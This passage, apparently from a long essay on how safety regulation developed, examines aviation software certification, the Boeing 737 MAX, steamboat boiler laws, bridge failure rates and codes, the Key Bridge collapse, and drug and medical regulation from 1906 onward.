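Nuclear reactors have a similar problem. The world had only about 400 of them in 2011, and their designs varied widely. Downer argues that nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, which aviation regulators only claim to do. A technology that changes quickly has the same disadvantage even if millions of people use it, because much of its record comes from versions that no longer exist.

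Downer gives no independent measure of how large a change is, which is a weakness in his argument. He cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regarded composite airliners as a radical innovation, but says this shows how conservative the engineers are. Unless someone can say in advance which changes are too large, almost any successful innovation could count as a small one.

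### Gaining confidence in stages

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) offer probably the best reply to Downer, at least for software, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They accept that tests cannot show that a failure rate is tiny, but argue that careful development and checking can make engineers confident that a program has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults will not fail dangerously, however long it runs.

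Let *p* be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and *q* the chance per flight that it fails if it does have one. The chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose there is a 99% chance that an aircraft's software has no faults, and that faulty software would fail on 1 in 10,000 flights. Faulty software would almost certainly fail at some point in a million flights, but there is only a 1% chance that the software is faulty. The chance of no software failure therefore never falls below 99%, even over the life of an entire fleet.

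Regulators also want protection in case it is. Rushby and colleagues find that, when *p* is above 0.9, past flights without a failure can support a useful prediction for a total about ten times as large. After a thousand test flights without a failure, a regulator could therefore approve a small fleet until the total reached 10,000, without first having to establish safety for the whole lifetime. If nothing failed, those 10,000 flights would justify continuing to 100,000, and three more steps would reach 100 million.

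This explains how a regulator could approve a new design without a long record, but it still needs a value for *p*. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers for their judgement or counting how many earlier programs never failed. The second method depends on the long record that Downer considers essential, and the first probably does too.

The staged method is also harder to use when the software keeps changing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes attempts to use confidence in one version of a self-driving system to justify confidence in the next. Some assume the new version is an improvement, which may be what the regulator needs to find out.

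Software can also cause a crash while doing what its designers specified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft are compatible with this finding because their software did what Boeing had specified.

### How standards slipped with the 737 MAX

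The MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

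The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything. In the MAX programme it delegated most of this work to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. That grade allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. A catastrophic grade would have ruled out the design, because the FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

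Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a small change. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Keeping a design stable can therefore lead people to check it less carefully, because it is familiar. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer observes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", so safety depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement.

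After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. If each aircraft flew 75,000 hours, that would be one crash per 24 million hours, a rate about 40 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other major regulators.

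The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to override it. The FAA required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. It also gave the agency more say over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees.

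These reforms concentrated on design, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that held the panel in place. Nobody died. The FAA limited 737 production and increased its inspections. Downer saw the missing bolts as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, because the mistake was easy to prevent, but he warned against drawing large conclusions from a few cases.

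In 2019, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

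## How did bridges and boilers come under safety codes?

Congress passed its first safety law, which dealt with steamboat boilers, 88 years before American pilots needed a federal licence. Steamboats carried most passengers on the Mississippi and other western rivers, and their high-pressure boilers sometimes exploded. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states passed similar laws in the next decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these state laws achieved almost nothing because each applied only to travel within one state.

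### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

At first, nobody understood why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

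Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

In April 1838 an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and Congress passed its first steamboat law that year. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

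The Act of 1852 was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government, whose inspectors could order changes at any time. It limited a boiler's working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

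Langlois and colleagues estimated the distance people travelled on the western rivers each year. Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

| Period | Federal law | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None until 1838 | About 940 | 26 |
| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | About 1,560 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | About 580 | 3 |

The death rate fell by about two-thirds after each law, but the 1838 Act probably did little to cause the first drop. Travel was already becoming safer, and Langlois and colleagues found no clear effect from the Act after accounting for that trend, as well as the age of the fleet and crowding on board.

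The economists did find an effect from the second law. In 1853–60, explosions per mile travelled were a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. Some of this improvement may have come from equipment that spread just before the Act, such as pumps that kept working while a boat was stopped. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in other years. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for the actual date. This supports the view that the law mattered, although a device that spread quickly around 1852 would have produced the same result.

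The law may also have mainly sped up improvements that were coming anyway. The explosion rate projected from the old trend was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate in 1860.

The data also cover only one region, include only eight years under the second Act, and come from a first draft. The draft lists the same passenger and crew mileage for 1830, its deadliest year per mile, as for 1828, although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter. Other counts differ widely. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted. The economists' figures imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so either most of the 700 died elsewhere or one of the counts is wrong.

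### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 Act did not apply to factory boilers, and it did not end disasters on the rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The Act's rules on pressure and iron fell well short of a full design code, though Design World slightly overstates the case in saying that there were no uniform standards for boilers at the time.

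The next year a group of businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut. It insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them. The inspectors of 1838 had earned their $5 whether or not the boiler later exploded, but an insurer had to pay for the damage. The company could also base its prices on half a century of boiler accidents.

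It is hard to tell how many lives the insurers saved. An insurer can refuse the worst boilers, so insured boilers would explode less often than others even if inspection achieved nothing.

In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed boiler rules, and manufacturers risked having to meet different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 and published a common code, dated 1914, in early 1915. The code had legal force only where a state or city adopted it, as many did.

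The code generally required a boiler to be strong enough to withstand five times its working pressure. Over the following decades the society reduced that margin to four, and in 1999 to three and a half for many pressure vessels. Engineers knew more about steel and welding by then, so they could use a smaller margin without necessarily accepting more risk. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but materials also improved, which makes it hard to isolate the code's effect.

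### How often nineteenth-century bridges fell

Aldrich (1999), in *Engineering Success and Disaster*, calculated that about 1 in 4,445 American iron railway bridges more than 20 feet long failed each year in 1888–89, compared with 1 in 726 wooden ones. These rates are probably too low, because the engineer who counted the failures left out trestles and many collapses that involved no train. The rate for iron is based on only 11 failures. If that rate had stayed constant, an iron bridge would have had about a 1.7% chance of failing within 75 years.

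Road bridges fell too. George Vose, an engineering professor who campaigned for public inspection, estimated in 1887 that at least forty American bridges of all kinds fell every year. He complained in *Bridge Disasters in America* that people noticed only when someone died. He wrote that nobody commented when a bridge in Illinois dropped three empty coal cars into a river in 1879.

American railways built cheaply because capital was expensive and traffic was light. Their builders joined the main parts of a bridge with pins, so a crew could put up a 160-foot span in less than nine hours. Riveting a similar span, as the British did, took ten days or more. But a pinned bridge could collapse if a single part broke, and trains often derailed. The most common cause of failure was a derailed train or its load hitting the bridge. In 1887 a bridge on the Baltimore & Ohio line collapsed after a locomotive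 threw a cow into its side.

Engineers argued about whether they were responsible when a bridge collapsed after being hit by a train. Theodore Cooper, one of the country's best-known bridge engineers, blamed railway management. Charles Stowell, New York's bridge inspector, replied that as long as trains ran into bridges, a safe bridge had to withstand the impact. By the early 1900s engineers had largely accepted rivets for short spans, and compressed-air tools had also made riveting cheaper.

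Some railways accepted a risk because removing it cost too much. An engineer at the Missouri Pacific calculated that guard rails for its roughly 10,000 bridges would cost about $80,000 a year in interest, more than the company would save even if the guard rails prevented every wreck. He counted the railway's savings, which may not have included all of the victims' losses.

### What changed after Ashtabula, the Tay and Quebec

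In December 1876 an iron bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under a passenger train and killed 89 people. Investigators found that its upper beams had a safety factor (strength divided by the load the designer expected) of only 1.6, when good practice required at least 5. Cooper thought the disaster had taught engineers nothing new, since any competent designer could have found the mistake.

After the Ashtabula bridge collapse, Ohio and federal bridge bills both failed, and the American Society of Civil Engineers could not agree on a model law. The lawsuits had more effect. They cost the railway over $600,000, about eight times the cost of the bridge, which Structure's *Ashtabula Bridge Failure* puts at $75,000. Railways across the country inspected their bridges that winter.

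New York started the first thorough state programme after a much smaller accident, a collapse that killed three people in 1883. It required railways to submit drawings and load calculations for every bridge, and hired Stowell to check them. Many companies strengthened their bridges before sending in the paperwork. In 1887, after a bridge near Boston fell and killed 23 people, Massachusetts required an engineer to inspect each railway bridge every two years. Its railways spent $1.8 million on bridge repairs and renewals the following year, compared with about $1.1 million a year in the early 1880s.

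Recorded bridge accidents on American railways fell from 38 a year in 1888–92 to 25 a year in 1896–1900, even though traffic and the number of bridges grew. Aldrich thinks replacing wood with metal probably did the most to make bridges safer, while better floors and inspections also helped.

Britain's Tay Bridge blew down in a storm in December 1879 with a train on it, killing everyone aboard, probably about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. A government inspector had approved the bridge the year before, but the rules did not require him to consider wind. In 1881 an official committee recommended that railway bridges be able to withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and the engineers of the Forth Bridge designed it to that standard.

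The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in August 1907 and killed 75 workers. Cooper, its consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span to 1,800 feet, which would have made it the longest in the world. The engineers underestimated how much the larger bridge would weigh, and its compression members buckled. Cooper had also resisted a government plan to have another engineer review his work.

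A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the bridge company's designer. It found that the profession did not know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, and it did not accuse the two of neglect or of trying to save money. The Canadian government appointed a board of engineers, which built a much heavier replacement. That bridge also had a fatal accident during construction in 1916, and it opened the next year.

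### From safety factors to probabilities

A safety factor does not measure how likely a structure is to fail, and its meaning depends on how engineers define strength. Wrought iron broke at about 50,000 pounds per square inch but began to deform permanently at about half that, so a safety factor of 5 against breaking was only about 2.5 against permanent deformation.

It also ignores how much strength and load vary. Modern codes account for this with a reliability index, β. In the simplest case, where strength and load vary independently and follow normal distributions,

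β = (*R* − *S*) / √(σ*R*² + σ*S*²)

Here *R* is the average strength, *S* is the average load over the period considered (usually the largest load expected in that time), and σ*R* and σ*S* are their standard deviations. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure.

Suppose a beam can carry 140 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 16 tonnes, and the heaviest load in its lifetime averages 70 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 12. The safety factor is 2. The average margin between strength and load is 140 − 70 = 70 tonnes, and its standard deviation is √(16² + 12²) = 20 tonnes, so β is 70/20 = 3.5. If the margin is normally distributed, the beam's chance of failing during its design life is about 2.3 in 10,000. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the safety factor would still be 2, but β would fall to 1.75 and the chance of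 failure would rise to about 4%.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a bridge code based on this method in 1994, with a target β of 3.5 and a design life of 75 years. That target equals a chance of failure of about 3 in a million per year, if the risk is spread evenly over the design life. The code's developers chose the target after calculating β for bridges designed under the older rules, much as Concorde's regulators started from the accident rate that airlines had already achieved.

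The target applies to the strength of individual parts, such as a girder, but bridges usually fail for other reasons. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes an analysis of more than 500 American bridge failures. Floods and scour (when water washes away the ground under the foundations) caused almost 53% of them, and collisions and overloads caused another 20%.

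That is more than 40 failures a year, about as many as Vose estimated, but among roughly 600,000 road bridges. The yearly rate was therefore about 1 in 14,000, more than 20 times the rate implied by β = 3.5. This does not show that the code is failing, because most of those bridges were older than the code and a bridge has many parts. A calculated probability for one girder is a poor estimate of the risk to a whole bridge.

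The calculation also leaves out mistakes. *Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010), a review of a book by the engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes Scheer's view that more detailed calculation could have prevented hardly any modern structural failure. Engineers had usually left some possibility out of their calculations or been rash.

### Do major bridges fail every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that some of the most famous bridge failures had happened about thirty years apart. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, summarises their study, which examined 143 structural accidents and picked out these:

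| Year | Bridge | What its engineers had not allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Iron ties meant to strengthen the beams also compressed and bent them |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | The force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Buckling of very large compression members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Movement of a light deck in the wind |
| About 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Buckling of steel plates with slight distortions and stresses from welding |

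Sibly and Walker argued that once each type of bridge had become routine, engineers extended it until a factor that had been unimportant became dangerous. Thirty years is roughly long enough for one generation of engineers to replace another, and the new generation inherits the method but may not know why its predecessors limited it.

Nineteenth-century engineers knew that wind could destroy suspension bridges, so they stiffened the decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually removed the stiffening to make bridges lighter and more elegant. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was more than twice as slender for its length. Several other suspension bridges had already begun to move in the wind. Four months after it opened,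 the Tacoma bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

This complicates Downer's argument that aviation is safe because each airliner differs only slightly from the last. Small changes can add up to a design very different from the one tested in service, and each success makes the next change look safe.

The thirty-year interval has much weaker support. It comes from five dates that Sibly and Walker selected from a long list of past failures, and they called it a point for discussion rather than a serious observation. According to American Scientist, Sibly's thesis was mainly about failures caused by extending existing designs. Because he looked for such failures, his cases cannot show how common they are. The Ashtabula bridge collapse killed more people than the Tay collapse, but it is missing from the pattern because its mistake was an old one.

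The engineer Henry Petroski gave the idea a fairer test by making a prediction. In 1993, according to the Geophysical Institute, he suggested that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from cables attached to towers, would fail around 2000. None did, and in a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), he proposed that London's Millennium Bridge might count as the failure instead. That footbridge closed within days of opening in 2000 because it swayed when crowds walked across it, but it did not collapse.

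Petroski, who died in 2023, suggested that major bridge failures come about every thirty years and that the next might come around 2030. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range", but he later excluded it because its connecting plates were simply too thin. If a failure can come seven years early or late, the prediction covers about half of every cycle, so a bridge that failed at a random time would have about an even chance of fitting.

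### The Key Bridge and the risk nobody calculated

Federal supervision of American road bridges came much later than the boiler laws. Epperson (2024), in *History of Bridge Failures and Fixes*, dates it to the collapse of the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967, which killed 46 people. One link in a suspension chain cracked, and the whole bridge fell because nothing else could carry the load, as with Stowell's pinned railway bridges. Congress then ordered national inspection standards, under which inspectors examine most road bridges every two years.

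A bridge can become more dangerous because the traffic around it changes, even if inspectors find no rust or cracks. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Ships using the port had grown much larger since the bridge opened in 1977.

In 1991, after a ship brought down Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge, AASHTO published a way to calculate the risk of such a collapse. The method multiplies the number of ships passing each year by the chance that a ship goes off course, the chance that it then hits a pier, and the chance that the impact brings down the bridge. With invented figures of 3,000 ships a year and chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, the result is 0.003 expected collapses a year, or about one every 330 years.

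The limit on a critical bridge's chance of collapse is 0.0001 a year, according to the investigators' report as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Maryland officials failed to conduct risk assessment*. Over 75 years, that adds up to about 0.75%, roughly 30 times the chance of failure implied by β = 3.5, although the 0.75% is for a whole bridge and β = 3.5 is for a single part.

The NTSB (2025) found that the Key Bridge's risk was almost 30 times this limit, or nearly 0.3% a year, which would add up to roughly 8% over 30 years. The pier that the *Dali* hit accounted for about half of this risk, at around 15 times the limit (WTOP, 2025).

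No rule required the calculation. Since 1994 federal rules have required designers of new bridges to limit the risk from ships, but AASHTO only recommended, in 1991 and again in 2009, that owners of existing bridges assess that risk. This is the leniency towards old hazards that Huber described. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had not done the assessment and could not give investigators the data they needed for it.

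The NTSB identified 68 other bridges in 19 states that were designed before the 1991 guidance and had no current assessment. It urged their owners to calculate their risk of collapse and reduce it if it was above the limit, but did not claim that the bridges were about to collapse.

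## How did medicine come to test treatments before releasing them?

In 1937 an American drug company could legally sell a medicine across the country without checking whether it was poisonous, just as Maryland was free not to calculate the Key Bridge's risk. Congress moved the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer in stages, and the two largest steps followed disasters.

### From honest labels to proof of safety

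At the start of the twentieth century, the United States had no federal rules against dangerous or useless drugs (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs. Makers of patent medicines fought the act, and their trade association asked why the government should not also ban misleading books on theology (American Heritage, *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*).

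Under the 1906 Act, a company could sell a drug without first showing the government anything. Officials had to prove that a label was false, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress banned such claims the next year, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. A former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh sold an extract of horsetail weed, called Banbar, as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed a jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found in his favour.

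Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, and it took five years to pass. The law professor David Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes the opposition in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Patent medicine companies wanted to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from seizing the same product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising, and apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of drug advertising. The drafters did not propose a general licensing system, which Cavers thought would have been politically impossible.

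In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger.

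Selling the untested mixture was legal. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. With help from local officials, they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, and the remaining six or so caused all the deaths.

Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. The bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, therefore proposed requiring companies to get a government finding that a new drug was not unsafe before selling it. The Senate approved this without debate in May 1938, and a similar provision became part of the Act that June. Congress had argued about labels and advertising for five years, but it accepted a form of licensing within months of the deaths.

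### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

The 1938 Act still favoured the applicant. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing its application unless the FDA objected, according to Clarke in *50 Years Ago*. It could also give an unapproved drug to doctors for research, and *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* notes that the company did not have to tell the FDA that anyone was testing the drug on people.

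In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA never approved it as a sedative, but the company had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that about 20,000 patients took the drug. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with birth defects.

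Senator Estes Kefauver was trying to pass a drug bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Drug companies and some doctors opposed it. In testimony collected in the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*, the chairman of the manufacturers' association warned that delaying a lifesaving drug could cause disease and death. An association board member who had been the FDA's medical director compared having a central authority settle medical disputes to a totalitarian system.

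News of Kelsey's decision revived the bill, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. A company now had to prove with well-controlled studies that its drug worked, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA had actively approved it. Researchers needed consent from the people they tested drugs on, and companies had to report harmful effects.

The new requirement to prove efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did help people sleep. Kelsey had used the 1938 safety rule to keep it off the American market. The tighter rules on experimental use dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the United States.

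Requiring proof of efficacy addressed a different problem: a harmless but useless drug can kill a patient who takes it instead of one that works, as Banbar did. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess 4,000 drugs that the agency had approved on safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had classed about 30% of products (1,051 of 3,443) as ineffective.

### How trials expose people gradually

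Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, credit the 1962 law with laying the groundwork for the modern system of phased trials. A company first tests a drug on animals, then sends the results and its plan for human trials to the FDA. Each phase exposes more people and begins only if the previous one went well enough. The final column below uses the 3/*p* rule to show how common a harm could still be, at 95% confidence, if nobody in the trial suffered it.

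| Stage | People who take the drug | Main purpose | A clean result rules out rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | Find a dose people can tolerate | 1 in 7 (20 people) to 1 in 27 (80 people) |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether it seems to work, and find common side effects | 1 in 100 (300 people) |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh its benefits against its harms | 1 in 1,000 (3,000 people) |
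| After approval | Sometimes millions | Find rare or delayed harms | 1 in 330,000 (a million people, if doctors report every case) |

Researchers can also expose volunteers to a drug gradually within a phase. In a London trial in 2006, researchers gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers within a couple of hours. All six became critically ill, though they survived. If the researchers had treated one volunteer and waited a day, the other five would probably have escaped harm. European regulators then advised companies to leave time between dosing the first few volunteers with a risky new drug.

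Several groups can stop a trial. The FDA can order a "clinical hold" if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. It wrote this procedure into its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* in 1987. The ethics board that approved the trial can withdraw its approval. Large trials usually have an independent committee that looks at the results while doctors and patients still do not know who is getting the drug.

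One such committee intervened in 1989 in a trial of encainide and flecainide, two drugs already on sale. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign after a heart attack, so many doctors assumed they saved lives. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Doctors treating patients one at a time had not noticed the difference, because some heart patients die with any treatment.

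The 3/*p* rule underestimates how many people a trial needs to detect harms like this, which also happen without the drug. Suppose a trial gives 1,500 people a drug and another 1,500 a placebo. If the expected number of heart attacks in the placebo group is 10 and the drug doubles the risk, the expected number in the drug group is 20. Chance alone often produces a gap nearly that large, so a standard statistical test would miss the doubled risk slightly more than half the time.

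Delayed harms are even harder to find. International guidance published by Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, suggests that companies follow 300 to 600 patients to detect delayed harms that affect 0.5% to 5% of people. Under the guidance, treating 100 patients for a full year is enough, but even if none of them has a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Trials also often include fewer than the 3,000 people in the table. The median number of patients studied before approval in Europe was about 1,700 for 161 standard medicines and 438 for 39 medicines for rare diseases.

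The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* warns that once a drug is approved, a much larger and more varied population may take it within a short time. The agency therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after approval, and it can change a drug's label, restrict its use or have it withdrawn. Many of these reports are voluntary, so some cases go unreported. The reports are also better at revealing an unusual illness than a small increase in a common problem such as heart attacks.

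### Heart transplants, and a pause without a law

Drug laws did not cover surgery, and surgeons could try a new operation without a regulator's approval. On 3 December 1967, Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town. His patient, Louis Washkansky, lived 18 days. Dozens of teams around the world carried out about 100 more heart transplants in 1968, but most of the early patients died within weeks or months. At Stanford University, which had one of the most experienced teams, only about 22% of that year's patients survived a year.

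Surgeons could already connect a new heart well enough, but they had much less control over the patient's immune system, which attacked the heart. The drugs that suppressed the immune system left patients vulnerable to infection. By 1970, the number of heart transplants had fallen below 20 a year.

The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey described this retreat in *The Courage to Fail* (1974) as a "clinical moratorium", in which doctors suspend a treatment that is still experimental. Surgeons stopped as their patients died, colleagues criticised them and hospitals lost confidence. No government or international body ordered the worldwide pause. Similarly, after most of the first dozen or so patients to have surgery on a narrowed heart valve died in the 1920s, surgeons largely abandoned the operation until the 1940s.

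Stanford kept transplanting hearts during the moratorium. Its team chose patients more carefully and, from the early 1970s, took tiny samples of the new heart to detect rejection before it became severe. By the late 1970s, about 65% of its patients survived for a year. In 1980 it began using ciclosporin, a drug that controlled rejection better, and one-year survival rose to about 80%. Other hospitals resumed heart transplants in the 1980s, and surgeons now perform thousands each year.

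The first recipients were dying anyway, so a very dangerous operation could be a reasonable choice for them. The decision of so many teams to try it at once is harder to justify. A hundred operations spread across dozens of hospitals left most teams with only a few cases, and surgeons could have learned that rejection was the main problem without these patients' deaths. Stanford's record suggests that a few teams could have learned more with fewer patients. Surgeons pulled back partly because the failures showed quickly. If most recipients had lived for five years and then died of the treatment, surgeons might have performed thousands of transplants before they stopped.

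### Safer anaesthesia

Anaesthesia also became much safer without a law like that of 1962, although the size of the improvement depends on which deaths are counted. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied almost 600,000 anaesthetics given in ten American hospitals in 1948–52. In 1954 they reported that anaesthesia was the main cause of death in 1 in 2,680 cases, and a main or important contributing cause in 1 in 1,560. The common claim that anaesthesia killed about 1 patient in 1,500 in the 1950s comes from the second figure.

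Beecher and Todd also found that the death rate was 1 in 370 when doctors used muscle relaxants, which were fairly new, compared with 1 in 2,100 when they did not. They suspected that the drugs themselves were toxic. Critics replied that doctors were still learning to use them. Muscle relaxants later became a routine part of surgery.

In 2012, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined studies from many countries and estimated that deaths caused solely by anaesthesia fell tenfold, from about 1 in 2,800 before 1970 to 1 in 29,000 in the 1990s and 2000s. Guohua Li and colleagues found a much lower rate in American death certificates from 1999–2005, about 1 in 120,000 hospital stays for surgery. But doctors do not always record anaesthesia on a death certificate, so that figure probably misses many deaths. Surgeons now operate on older and sicker patients, which would hide some of the improvement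 in safety.

Better drugs, training and monitoring all probably helped make anaesthesia safer. Insurers also had a role, as they did with boilers. In the mid-1980s Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients, partly because anaesthetic accidents were costing their insurer so much. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood became standard in many countries before any trial had shown that they saved lives. In a study published in 1993, Danish researchers randomly assigned about 20,800 patients to have a monitor or not. Staff noticed far more episodes of low oxygen in the monitored patients, but the researchers found no clear difference in deaths. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, only about two such deaths would be expected in a group that size, so the study was too small to show whether the monitors saved lives.

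### How much risk a patient should accept

The acceptable risk of a medicine still depends on what would happen to the patient without it. Since 1987 the FDA has had formal rules for giving promising experimental drugs to people with life-threatening diseases and no good alternative. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some of these patients ask a company directly for a drug that has completed phase 1 trials, without the FDA's permission, though the company can refuse.

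The FDA may also approve a drug for a serious disease based on early signs that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 had used this "accelerated approval". The early sign can be a poor guide to whether patients benefit, as irregular heartbeats were. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although the agency's own advisers doubted that it helped patients. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. Herder (2023) argues in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that the problem goes beyond aducanumab and that the FDA needs structural reform to restore its commitment to scientific rigour.

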